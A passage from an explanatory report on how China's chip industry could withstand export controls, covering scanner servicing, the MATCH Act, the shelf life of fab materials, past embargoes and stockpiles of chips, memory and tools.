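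Scanners could follow the same pattern as Russia's aircraft, with the laser as the equivalent of the engine. Most might keep working, while models whose lasers nobody could replace stood idle. But airlines have some advantages over fabs. Thousands of similar aircraft are in service worldwide, and many independent workshops and dealers handle their parts. Far fewer companies own immersion scanners, and nearly all the scanners come from one maker, which makes smuggled parts easier to trace. Scanners also have to be accurate to a few nanometres. Russia's experience shows that a large industry can keep operating for two years without official support, but it doesn't provide a failure rate for scanners.

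### How fast the scanner fleet might shrink

The three rates below are estimates of the share of working scanner capacity a country would lose each year after its stored spares ran out. A machine that runs more slowly or less accurately counts as a partial loss. The last column applies the rates to China's roughly 300 machines, assuming AI chips need 100 of them.

| | Capacity lost each year | Left after five years | Time for 300 scanners to fall to 100 |
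|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5% | 77% | 21 years |
| Middle | 20% | 33% | 5 years |
| Fast | 50% | 3% | 1.6 years |

The slow rate requires good local engineers who can move parts freely between scanners, and a reliable domestic source of lasers. The middle rate is close to the 19% in the example where engineers never move parts between scanners. It is also plausible if they do move parts but have too few lasers or the scanners lose accuracy. The fast rate matches CNAS's claim if "significantly degrade" means that half the capacity is gone after a year.

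For China, the middle rate seems the most reasonable starting point. The slow rate depends on Chinese lasers that haven't yet been proven in large numbers of ASML's scanners. The fast rate would mean that former ASML engineers, independent repair firms and hundreds of donor machines helped very little. If fabs had stockpiled two years' worth of laser chambers and other spares, even the fast decline might not begin for two years.

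Etching and deposition machines would probably decline more slowly, since China has already run American ones for years without their makers' help and can replace many of them with its own. ChinaTalk describes Chinese etching and deposition technology as at or near the level advanced chips require, but the domestic machines might work more slowly, and toolmakers couldn't replace a whole fleet at once.

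### The law and the MATCH Act

American citizens and companies need a licence to service any equipment at China's advanced fabs, whether remotely or in person. Dutch and Japanese firms face few such limits, and McGuire says allied companies still have staff on site at SMIC and Huawei fabs.

The MATCH Act would close this gap. A March 2026 draft in the U.S. House gave allies 150 days to adopt matching controls. After that, the United States would claim authority over foreign machines that contain American technology, require a licence for all servicing at the listed fabs and refuse those licences as a matter of policy. The April substitute allows 240 days, with a possible 60-day extension. It still requires a licence for servicing but no longer orders officials to refuse it. However, a reporting clause suggests that they should treat servicing as strictly as exports. Both versions define servicing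 broadly, including calibration, repair, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance practice.

Two details in the April text would weaken the effect. Existing foreign-owned plants in China would be exempt, so Samsung and SK Hynix could keep servicing their memory factories there, and some of their parts and expertise might then reach Chinese fabs. The Act would also expire after five years, although ChinaTalk describes its controls as nearly permanent. At the middle rate, a Chinese fleet of 300 scanners would still have about 100 left by then.

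The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the MATCH Act on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. In July, senior senators planned to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved this plan for the MATCH Act and two other export-control bills. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass* (Faisal, 2026).

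Five days later the outcome was uncertain again. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might not be included in the defense bill. If Congress can't agree on changes in time, it may not take up the act until 2027.

The Dutch government formally rejected the proposed MATCH Act in November, arguing that each country should decide its own export controls and that the Act poses an economic risk to ASML (IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026)). China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue. Members of the Dutch parliament support the government, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned to lobby against the Act in Washington on 9 and 10 December. 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports that ASML calls the Act a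 bad idea that would speed up the development of Chinese tools.

That last argument may be partly right, since fabs that lost service would have more reason to take scanners apart and copy them. CNAS replies that China has been trying to build its own chip industry for over a decade and will continue whatever its suppliers do.

ASML could also face legal trouble whether or not it obeyed an American ban. Under decrees from 2026, China can severely punish a foreign firm that drops a contract because of another country's sanctions, according to IO+. If ASML ignored the ban, it could lose access to American parts. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the work to continue, and Washington gave up within months. ChinaTalk thinks the Dutch and Japanese would resist less this time, because they have discussed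 tool controls with Washington for years and have already accepted some American authority over such exports.

Washington could restrict servicing without passing the MATCH Act. McGuire proposes that the Commerce Department use an existing rule against handling illegally exported goods. The department would declare that advanced Chinese fabs probably contain such goods, and foreign firms would then need a licence to service machines there. This could take effect sooner than the MATCH Act, whose April version would give Chinese fabs eight to ten months to buy spare parts before its controls applied to countries that hadn't adopted their own.

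## Process materials that can be stored, and for how long

Besides working machines, a fab needs a steady supply of the materials it uses up in making each wafer. A country can stockpile some of these before an embargo because they keep for years, but others spoil within months.

### What a fab uses up

The storage times below are approximate, because they vary with the exact product and the way a fab stores it.

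| Material | Use | How long it keeps | Main suppliers | Reuse and substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Transfers the mask's pattern to the wafer | 6–12 months | Japan | No reuse; substitutes need long testing |
| Neon | Makes up most of the gas in a scanner's laser | No limit | China, United States, formerly Ukraine | Recyclable; no substitute |
| Helium | Cools wafers and carries other gases | No limit as a gas, weeks as a liquid | United States, Qatar | Partly recyclable; no good substitute |
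| Fluorine compounds | Etch wafers, clean machines, deposit tungsten | One to several years | Japan, South Korea, China | Little reuse; other makers can often supply them |
| Wet chemicals | Clean wafers and develop photoresist | Often 1–2 years, less for hydrogen peroxide | Many countries | Some acids are recyclable |
| Polishing slurry and pads | Flatten each layer | Slurry 6–12 months, pads 1–2 years | United States, Japan | Little reuse; substitutes need testing |
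| Metal targets | Supply the metal for thin films | Many years | Japan, United States, China | Recyclers recover the leftover metal |
| Quartz and seal kits | Line and seal the machines' chambers | Many years | United States, Japan, Germany | Fabs can clean and reuse some quartz |
| Blank wafers | Form the base of the chips | A year or more, longer with recleaning | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | Chinese substitutes exist |
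| Photomasks | Hold the circuit pattern | Years, with cleaning | Japan for the blanks | Reusable, but only for the same design |

Chipmakers publish little about their inventories. Neon stocks are the best documented. *Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)* (2022), a briefing from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites media estimates that chipmakers hold one to 12 months' supply of neon, with smaller firms holding less. For most other materials, one to three months is a reasonable guess.

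Storing more of the durable materials mainly takes money and space. At an assumed price of $120 per blank wafer, a year's supply for SMIC's advanced lines would cost about $65 million, or roughly 2% of one quarter's revenue for the company. A photomask can print thousands of wafers, so a fab that looks after its masks can keep making its existing chips, but it needs new masks for every new design.

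Helium is harder to store than the other gases. Suppliers ship it as a liquid at about −269 °C, in containers that keep it cold for only about six weeks before the helium starts to escape. Larger reserves need high-pressure tanks or underground storage. The United States produces a lot of helium but depends on other countries for some other materials. A speaker at a 2023 conference held by the industry association SEMI named China as an important source of ceria carbonate, a raw material for polishing slurry.

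### Why photoresist is the hard case

Photoresist is a solution of resin and a light-sensitive compound. The scanner's light changes the resist so that a developer can wash away either the exposed or the unexposed parts. In the bottle, the light-sensitive compound slowly breaks down and particles can form. According to *Storage and Handling of Photoresists and Ancillaries*, a guide from the German supplier MicroChemicals, aged resist often develops more slowly and with less contrast, which makes narrow features harder to open.

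Photoresist can be used long after its expiry date in undemanding processes, but demanding ones may need a different exposure dose or developing time even before that date. Storage at 5–10 °C slows the ageing. The guide mostly covers simpler resists than AI chips need, but a 7 nm-class process leaves less room for changes in dose or developing time.

Most photoresists last about a year from production, and part of that has passed by the time they reach the fab. The *Shelf Life Policy* of Kayaku Advanced Materials, an American company, gives its resists 12 to 13 months and guarantees at least six months from shipment. MicroChemicals' *Overview of the possible critical shelf lifes for photoresists* (2021) guarantees only three months on delivery, though customers usually get more. TrendForce (2025) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's figure of three to six months for high-end resists, and a pseudonymous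 columnist quoted by Asia Times gives six to 12 months for resists in general. The figures may differ partly because some count from production and others from delivery.

A fab can't usefully stockpile more resist than it can use before the resist expires, however much money it has. If resist arrives with six months left and the fab uses the oldest bottles first, it can store at most six months' supply, because any more would expire before the fab could use it. A country could try to store the dry ingredients, which probably keep longer, and mix the resist itself, but it would need the maker's recipe and the ability to reach the same purity.

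Resist is also matched to a particular process. Immersion scanners need ArF resist, which responds to light from an argon fluoride laser, while older scanners use other types. Engineers then choose the film thickness, baking temperature, exposure dose and small mask corrections to suit one resist product. A competitor's ArF resist might print lines that are slightly too wide under the same settings.

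Japanese companies control roughly 80% of the world photoresist market, according to Tom's Hardware, and Chinese firms supply less than 5% of China's ArF and EUV resist. China hoped to make 40% of all its photoresist by 2026, up from about 10% in 2024, but that target includes types much simpler than ArF and EUV.

### Replacing a resist, step by step

Before a fab relies on a new resist, it has to show that the resist prints accurately and produces chips that last, a process called requalification. Chipmakers don't publish a standard timetable for this, so the durations below are estimates for a demanding layer.

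| Step | What engineers do | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Check the material | Measure purity, particles and thickness of the film in several batches | 1 month |
| Print test patterns | Vary the dose and focus, then adjust baking, developing and perhaps the mask | 2 months |
| Make complete chips | Process similar wafers with the old and new resists and compare yields | 3 months |
| Test reliability | Run the chips hot for about 1,000 hours | 1.5 months |
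| Increase production | Move more wafers to the new resist and watch for differences between batches | 2 months |

Testing a substitute resist takes nine or ten months in total if everything works the first time. If the yield is poor, engineers may have to make another round of complete chips, which adds three months. In an emergency, a fab could accept lower yields and start volume production before the reliability tests finish, perhaps cutting the total to six months. Even that may be longer than its old resist lasts, so a country needs to start testing substitutes before an embargo.

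Simpler materials need testing too. The Joint Research Centre reports that certifying a new source of gas can take several months to more than a year.

### Japan's controls on South Korea in 2019

On 4 July 2019, Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (used to etch and clean chips) and fluorinated polyimide (used in flexible displays). Japan cited security concerns, though news media mostly saw the controls as retaliation for Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour. In the first five months of that year, Japan had supplied 92% of South Korea's photoresist imports, 94% of its polyimide imports and 44% of its hydrogen fluoride imports, according to CGTN's *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea?* (2019).

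Only the trade in hydrogen fluoride collapsed. Japan's exports to South Korea fell by 83.7% between June and July, to 479 tonnes (The Japan Times, 2019). In *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, Makioka and Zhang (2024) compared these exports with Japan's sales of other goods and to other countries. They estimate that the controls reduced the value of hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 96.8% in the third quarter, and find that these exports were still depressed in 2021.

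Resist imports from Japan jumped in July, probably because Korean firms were buying ahead, then dipped for a few months and recovered. The controls covered only EUV resist and a few other special types, which make up less than 1% of the customs category by quantity. Japan also granted licences fairly soon. It had approved two shipments of resist by late August, when it approved the first shipment of hydrogen fluoride (Kim 2019, *Japan OKs 1st shipment of hydrogen fluoride to S. Korea*). In December it let exporters apply for three-year resist licences (Shilov 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*).

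Samsung and SK Hynix got through the first 100 days without a setback in production, the Korean newspaper ETNews reported. They used as little of each material as they could, reused some of it and looked worldwide for other suppliers. They had also been preparing since late 2018. It isn't clear how much they had in stock, but an opinion piece, 愛傳媒's *大陸不是南韓 日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」* (2026), claims that Korea's largest technology firms used up their stocks within three months. If so, the replacements arrived at about the time the stocks ran out.

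Samsung began using hydrogen fluoride from China and Taiwan in part of its production in mid-August, about six weeks after the controls began. The Korean supplier Soulbrain planned to finish a new plant and send samples to both chipmakers in October, and to have its product in full use from the end of November. That would be nearly five months after the controls began, for a much simpler material than resist. For EUV resist, Samsung turned to a Belgian joint venture of the Japanese firm JSR. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the controls raised the value of South Korea's resist imports from Belgium by 947.5%, mostly because the country was buying more expensive resist rather than a larger amount.

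Korean chip exports fell in the last quarter of 2019, but world demand for memory was weak at the time, and Makioka and Zhang consider the evidence inconclusive. They also find a sharp, temporary drop in imports of chipmaking machines, perhaps because firms postponed purchases while they were unsure of their supply of materials.

South Korea had options that a fully embargoed country would lack. Japan let some shipments through, other countries could sell what it withheld, and the Belgian resist came from a company that was half Japanese. South Korea has since made more of its own general-purpose materials, but Digital Today reports that its most advanced processes again depend on Japan.

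### The neon shortage of 2022

Neon makes up about 95% of the gas in the lasers of DUV scanners. It doesn't react, but impurities build up, so engineers have to change the gas regularly. TechCentral reports estimates that two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, made 45% to 54% of the world's chip-grade neon before Russia's invasion. Both had stopped production by 11 March 2022. Chipmakers had used about 540 tonnes in 2021, so the shutdown removed roughly 240 to 290 tonnes of supply a year.

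South Korea's import price for neon rose from $122,000 a tonne in January 2022 to $2.9 million in June (Son (2022)), yet no major chipmaker reported closing a fab for lack of it. In *Semiconductor “cold wave” and the impact of localization in South Korea*, a gas seller's repost of Korean news, an industry official credits stocks of about three months and fixed-price contracts with preventing a big shock before mid-2022. By early 2023 the price had dropped to $53,700 a tonne, partly because demand for chips had weakened.

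The industry was better prepared in 2022 because neon prices had spiked before. They reportedly rose by more than 600% when Russia occupied Crimea in 2014, according to USITC (2022), the US trade commission. Chipmakers then looked for suppliers outside Ukraine, and laser makers cut neon use by 25% to 70% with new software and better gas handling. Asia Business Daily's *Despite the Russia-Ukraine Conflict, the Impact on Korean Semiconductors is 'Minimal'* reported that Samsung and SK Hynix expected little harm in 2022 because of these changes.

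New production helped as well. The steelmaker Posco and the gas company TEMC shipped South Korea's first domestic neon in January 2022, and by October it met 40% of SK Hynix's needs. In 2024, SK hynix announced that it could recover 72.7% of its used neon. A fab that did this would need to buy only 27.3% as much:

3 months' stock ÷ 0.273 ≈ 11 months

A neon shortage is therefore unlikely to stop a Chinese fab. China had about half of the world's neon purification plants in 2018 and supplied 60% of South Korea's neon imports in 2021. The United States also produces neon. SPIE's *Noble gases and the shock of war* describes a plant in Texas, built after the 2014 shortage, with a planned output of 40 million litres a year. That is about 36 tonnes, or 7% of what the world's chipmakers used in 2021, somewhat less than the US share of wafer fabrication.

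### Shortages in 2025 and 2026

The Iran war cut off about 30% of the world's helium supply in 2026, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Taiwan was especially exposed because its chipmakers had bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025 (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). By July, the United States had become the main helium supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026).

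Governments also began to protect their own supplies. China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July (Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*), and in October the United States classed helium as a critical material (St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

The shortage doesn't seem to have reduced chip production much. SMIC, for example, was still running close to full capacity in the second quarter. But the war lasted 106 days and drained stocks of several chipmaking materials, which suppliers then had to rebuild (Chen 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix suppliers seek war-cost payback after US-Iran shock*). If a second disruption had come soon afterwards, stocks would have been much smaller. The war also reduced supplies of naphtha, an oil product used to make photoresist. TrendForce's *Japan Photoresist Suppliers Flag Shortage* (2026)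 reported in April that Japanese photoresist makers had warned of a possible shortage.

Rumours that Japan had stopped selling resist to China spread in December 2025 and again in June 2026. Asia Business Daily's *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"* treated the first as fact. TrendForce doubted it, partly because the companies supposedly involved included Canon and Nikon, which make lithography machines rather than resist. According to Chinese customs data cited by 愛傳媒, resist imports from Japan rose slightly in the first five months of 2026, to 21,100 tonnes.

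Those data don't rule out a cut in the most advanced types, which make up little of the total weight. 愛傳媒 repeats a blogger's claims that Japan now takes up to 90 days instead of 30 to approve shipments, and that new orders for ArF resist have almost stopped. Neither claim is well sourced. If they're true, the delay alone would matter to fabs that can hold only a few months' supply. According to TrendForce, a temporary halt in deliveries from the Japanese company Shin-Etsu in 2021 reportedly cut SMIC's efficiency by about 20%.

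Chip packaging also depends on a Japanese company, Ajinomoto, which makes more than 95% of the insulating film in the layered boards beneath advanced chips. In August 2026 it reportedly told Chinese customers that it would cut deliveries by 30% (James 2026, *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*). China makes less than 5% of the film it needs, and Chinese suppliers are still trying to qualify substitutes.

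Since 8 September, China has required importers of Japanese dichlorosilane to pay deposits of up to 99.2% (Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). Fabs use this gas to lay down thin films, and Japan is the leading producer of the purest grade, according to Fortune (2026). By making imports more expensive, the deposits may give Chinese producers more customers before an embargo forces fabs to switch. Other countries also have reason to hold stocks, since China limits exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium (권 (2026), in *中 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실*) and tungsten (Ma (2026), in *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?*).

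### The first material to run out

A production line stops when it runs out of any material that it needs and can't replace. For each material:

time it lasts = the smaller of (stock ÷ monthly use) and remaining shelf life

The shortest of these times sets the limit for the whole line. Suppose a fab loses all foreign supplies and has the following stocks:

| Material | Stock at the normal rate of use | Remaining shelf life | Lasts for |
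|---|---|---|---|
| ArF photoresist | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Polishing slurry | 8 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| Neon, with recycling | 11 months | No limit | 11 months |
| Metal targets | 36 months | No limit | 36 months |

The fab can run for six months. More neon, more metal or more of the same resist wouldn't extend that. A wafer spends about three months in the fab, so the last ones would have to start by about month three to be finished.

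Suppose a domestic resist is ready after ten months. By then the fab has been idle for four months, and its remaining two months' worth of slurry has just expired. Stopping the line saved the neon and metal but not the materials that spoil, so the fab needs a new source of slurry before it can restart.

In China, ArF resist would probably run out first. Advanced lines without a Chinese substitute might last three months with small or old stocks, six months with moderate preparation, and 12 months with fresh resist and careful cold storage. AI chip production could continue longer if officials reserved the scarce Chinese resist for it. Huawei's logic dies take only about 1% to 3% of the country's immersion printing, based on the earlier estimates of scanners and yields, although HBM would need some too. A small domestic supply might therefore be enough, as long as SMIC had already qualified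 it for every layer that needs ArF resist.

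## Buying ahead of export controls

Photoresist spoils within months, but chips, memory and machines keep for years. A country's stock of these when an embargo begins depends largely on how much warning it had. Chinese buyers have usually had months of warning, and sometimes more than a year.

### Where the warning comes from

Export controls take time to write, and details leak while officials argue over the text, suppliers lobby against it, and allied governments negotiate over who will stop selling what. Even after publishing a rule, a government often gives companies time to finish existing orders. Until the rule takes effect, suppliers can legally sell whatever they can make, and a customer who expects to be cut off has a strong reason to buy it.

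| What the control covers | First clear warning | In force | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that TSMC made for Huawei | US rule of May 2020 | September 2020 | 4 months |
| Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips | US controls on faster chips, October 2022 | October 2023 | 12 months |
| ASML's NXT:1980i scanner | US-Dutch-Japanese deal, January 2023 | September 2024 | 20 months |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Press report, August 2024 | December 2024 | 4 months |

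The A800 and H800 were versions of Nvidia's A100 and H100 with slower links between chips, which kept them just within the October 2022 limits. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, US officials understood by December 2022 that selling these chips defeated the purpose of the controls, but they did not stop the sales until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China from October 2022 to October 2023 exceeded $9 billion, though that includes some chips that few people use for AI.

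The scanner gap was longer because the controls involved three governments. The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022 and reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan in late January 2023. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, written soon afterwards, predicted that the two allies would need months to publish their rules. The Dutch government restricted ASML's best immersion scanners in late 2023. It did not extend its licence requirement to the older NXT:1980i, which can also print 7 nm-class chips, until September 2024.

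The warning for HBM came in August 2024, when Bloomberg reported that Washington planned to stop sales to all of China. The US government announced the rule on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. IFP's *The H20 Problem* puts the time between the leak and the controls at nearly six months, but the announcement came about four months after the Bloomberg report. CSIS calls the episode an "egregious failure" and compares it to debating a surprise attack, then deciding to attack without the surprise.

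A country can keep buying equipment after an American export control takes effect if other supplier countries haven't matched it. Patel and colleagues report that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls on chipmaking tools six months late or never. In the meantime, Chinese fabs order years' worth of equipment from Japanese suppliers, who charge extra for fast delivery.

### Huawei's first stockpile

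Huawei began storing chips at the end of 2018, just after Canada arrested its finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, according to Thurrott's *Huawei's Plan for the U.S. Blacklisting?*. Notebookcheck cites a report that by May 2019 Huawei had six to 12 months' supply of key parts and about three months' supply of less important ones. CFR's *Did Huawei's Chip Stockpiling Bring China's 2018 Trade Surplus Down?* gives a similar range and examines whether the purchases were large enough to affect China's trade balance. Even without stockpiling, Huawei accounted for an estimated 8–9% of world chip demand.

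The United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in May 2019. The head of Huawei's chip design unit, HiSilicon, then told staff that the company's chip reserves would last at least a year (Yicai Global's *Huawei Chip Stocks Will Last Over One Year*). Huawei has said it spent $23.45 billion on stockpiling in 2019.

The blacklist restricted American suppliers, but TSMC could still make the chips HiSilicon designed. The May 2020 rule ended that, but gave TSMC 120 days to complete orders Huawei had placed before 15 May (Fortune, 2020). A Chinese industry expert quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Huawei Focuses on Semiconductor Stockpiling During US Sanctions Grace Period* estimated that Huawei's last rush order covered about half a year of supply.

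Huawei's phone processors lasted much longer than outsiders expected. In June 2020, Caixin's *Huawei Has a Sanction-Proof Pile of Processors, but They Won't Last Long* (2020) estimated that they would last at least until the end of the year. In March 2021, an analyst at the market research firm Counterpoint expected them to run out by the middle of that year (Barrett, 2021, *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off*). They lasted until 2022. HiSilicon's share of the world market for phone processors fell from 16% in the second quarter of 2020 to zero by the third quarter of 2022, according to Counterpoint figures in TechNode's *Huawei's chip company HiSilicon market share down to 0 in 2022 Q3* (2022). SiliconANGLE's *Huawei has finally depleted its stockpile of advanced chips for smartphones* (2022) reported that Counterpoint had also checked with Huawei's distributors.

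Huawei made the processors last by selling fewer phones. Asia Times reports that TSMC stopped making them on 15 September 2020, that Huawei slowed its phone output that autumn, and that in November it sold its Honor brand so that Honor could buy foreign chips again. A six-month stockpile lasts two years if output falls to a quarter of its normal level. Small remainders can last longer. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Teardown Shows 5nm Chip Made in Taiwan, Not China* (2024) reports that a Huawei laptop contained a processor TSMC had made in 2020.

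Huawei's network business fared better. TSMC shipped more than 2 million chips for 5G base stations before the deadline, enough to supply Chinese carriers through at least 2021, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. Huawei instead ran short of less important components. The local substitutes for those parts may have made the base stations use more power, and Huawei promised to pay part of the carriers' extra electricity bills.

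Huawei also had 18 to 24 months' supply of Intel server processors and Xilinx programmable chips (CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020)). But much of this stock was probably already out of date, according to TechSpot's *Huawei has spent billions on a two-year stockpile of American chips*.

Barrett concludes that stockpiling chips did little for Huawei's phone sales. Sales are a harsh test, because Huawei's phones had also lost Google's apps in 2019, which hurt sales abroad regardless of chips. A fairer test is whether the stockpile lasted until a replacement arrived. It ran out about a year before SMIC's processor for Huawei's phones appeared in August 2023.

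### Dies and memory for AI chips

Logic dies were one of the two main parts of Huawei's stockpile for AI chips. Huawei got them by deception, in violation of US export controls. TSMC thought it was making them for another company, Sophgo. Government officials told CSIS that there were more than 2 million dies, while Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million.

The price gives a rough check on the number of dies. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers this way. At an assumed $10,000 each, that would be 50,000 wafers, with room for about 4 million dies. Huawei would have 2 million working dies if half of them worked, or 2.9 million if 73% did. CSIS reports that about 41.5% of the Nvidia chips TSMC made on its 7 nm process in 2020 were free of defects. Huawei's dies are smaller, and TSMC had four more years to improve, so either yield is possible.

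Most of the memory came legally from Samsung, which was struggling to sell its HBM to Western chip designers. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in the four weeks between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date. Stacks from other sources brought the total to 13 million.

An Ascend 910C needs two logic dies and eight stacks of memory, so the two stores were enough for similar numbers of chips:

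2.9 million dies ÷ 2 ≈ 1.45 million chips

13 million stacks ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million chips

Samsung's 11.4 million stacks alone were enough for 1.43 million chips, almost exactly the number that the dies allowed. The older Ascend 910B uses the same proportions, with one die and four stacks. Even twice as many dies would have allowed only about 12% more chips, because memory would have run out. If CSIS's lower figure is right, the dies were enough for only about 1 million 910Cs. SMIC could supply more dies, but Chinese suppliers could not yet do the same for memory.

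CSIS's sources say that about 75% of 910Cs survive packaging, which would leave a little under 1.1 million working chips from the 2.9 million dies.

### How the store ran down

Epoch AI reconstructs how much memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks and that 80% of its chips survived packaging. The number of stacks used then follows from the number of chips made:

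| | Stacks of HBM |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the foreign HBM in China | 10.4 million |
| Used for about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs | 1.5 million |
| Used for about 610,000 Ascend 910Cs | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because Huawei smuggled in HBM during 2025 and so saved that many chips' worth of its own stock. Epoch AI therefore forecasts 430,000 910Cs for 2026, out of 1.5 million AI chips in all, with the stockpile used up by the end of that year.

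The remainder depends heavily on how much of the foreign memory Huawei is assumed to have received. With 70% of it, Huawei would have had enough left for only 150,000 chips, and with all of it, enough for 540,000. The smuggling estimate is even less certain. Epoch AI bases it on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls it speculative.

As with the phone processors, an early forecast was too pessimistic. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year and Huawei to make fewer than a million AI chips in 2026. They had dismissed slower memory, which about half of Huawei's 2026 chips now use. The slower memory kept the number of chips rising while the stockpile of HBM ran out, though it didn't replace the missing HBM.

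After packaging losses, the 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.3 million 910Cs, more than a year and a half of production at Huawei's 2025 rate. Epoch AI's totals imply that each 910C is equivalent to 0.8 H100s, so the stacks could supply about 1 million H100-equivalents, or two and a half weeks of Nvidia's production in 2026.

### The rush for chipmaking tools

SMIC was stockpiling chipmaking machines by 2020. KrASIA's *China's SMIC stockpiles chip equipment to counter US restrictions*, a reprint of a Nikkei Asia report, quotes industry sources who said SMIC had ordered more machines than its expansion plans required and more than a year's supply of the parts that wear out. SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers were also setting up a central warehouse of shared parts. SMIC raised its planned investment for 2020 from $3.1 billion to $6.7 billion, though one of its chief executives denied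 that it was buying ahead. Some machines hadn't arrived when Washington told American suppliers in late September that they would need licences to ship to SMIC.

The largest wave of buying came after 2022. Chinese firms spent $38 billion with the five leading toolmakers in 2024, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigative report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP. That was 66% more than in 2022, which implies spending of about $23 billion in 2022. China provided 39% of the five companies' revenue in 2024. TrendForce reports that its share ranged from 36% at ASML and Applied Materials to 44% at Tokyo Electron.

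Purchases of immersion scanners rose fastest:

| ASML's financial year | Share of its immersion scanners sold to China |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 45% |
| 2024 | 70% |

When Dutch rules stopped ASML from selling its newer models to China, Chinese orders for them fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

Some of this buying was not stockpiling, because China was also building many fabs for simpler chips and would have bought more tools anyway. Chinese firms spent $15 billion more on tools in 2024 than in 2022, which is a rough upper limit on how much they bought ahead that year, unless they were already buying ahead in 2022. China's share of ASML's revenue has since dropped from 36% to about a fifth, as one would expect if fabs had bought early. But ASML's sales to the rest of the world have also grown with the AI boom, which would lower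 China's share too.

Some tools clearly went into storage. Industry sources told CSIS that by December 2024 SMIC had enough immersion scanners for 85,000 wafers a month at its two advanced fabs in Shanghai. Half of that capacity was meant for the fab that makes 7 nm-class chips, but that fab was producing only 20,000 wafers a month. It lacked American machines for etching, deposition and inspection.

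Three other Chinese fabs had those machines. Two of them, SiEn and Pensun, had told American suppliers that they would make only simpler chips, and then had too few customers to keep everything they bought in use. CSIS's source describes their strategy as "buy everything you can, while you can". SMIC agreed to buy the machines in late 2024. By early 2025 it had most or all of them on site and expected to reach 50,000 7 nm-class wafers a month by the end of the year.

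Huawei has built a network of fabs this way. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) estimated in October 2024 that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools that year. It had spent almost nothing in 2022 and was now the world's fourth-largest buyer. They note that a chipmaker can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them to a factory that couldn't have bought them. The memory maker CXMT stored years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be added to the Entity List, though it had not been added by late 2025.

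China's fabs could therefore keep expanding under an embargo on new tools until they had installed the machines in their warehouses, provided those machines made up complete production lines. Nobody outside China has published a count of the stored machines.

### What a stockpile costs

A buyer has to pay for a stockpile long before using it. Huawei's rush to buy chips helped cut its cash flow by 61.5% in 2020, to $5.4 billion, according to Barrett. Financing $1 billion of stored goods at 8% interest costs $80 million a year.

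Stored chips also lose value as newer ones improve. CSIS uses the rule of thumb that computing performance per dollar doubles about every two years. The price of a given amount of performance then falls by 29% a year:

1 − 2^(−1/2) ≈ 0.29

A buyer suffers this loss if the embargo never comes, because it could have waited and bought better chips. An embargo would stop it from buying the newer chips and make its old ones more valuable.

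A third problem with stockpiling is that stored parts may not fit later designs. Most of the Samsung memory is HBM2E, an older generation, in stacks of 16 GB. The Ascend 950DT has room for four stacks and needs at least 24 GB in each, at speeds that HBM2E can't reach. Huawei can use the old memory only by continuing to make the 910C, whose large logic dies are hard for SMIC to produce. A company that stores parts for several years has to guess what its future designs will need or keep an old design in production.

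### When storing pays

A buyer should add to a stockpile if, over the same period,

chance of a cut-off × loss the store would prevent > cost of holding the store

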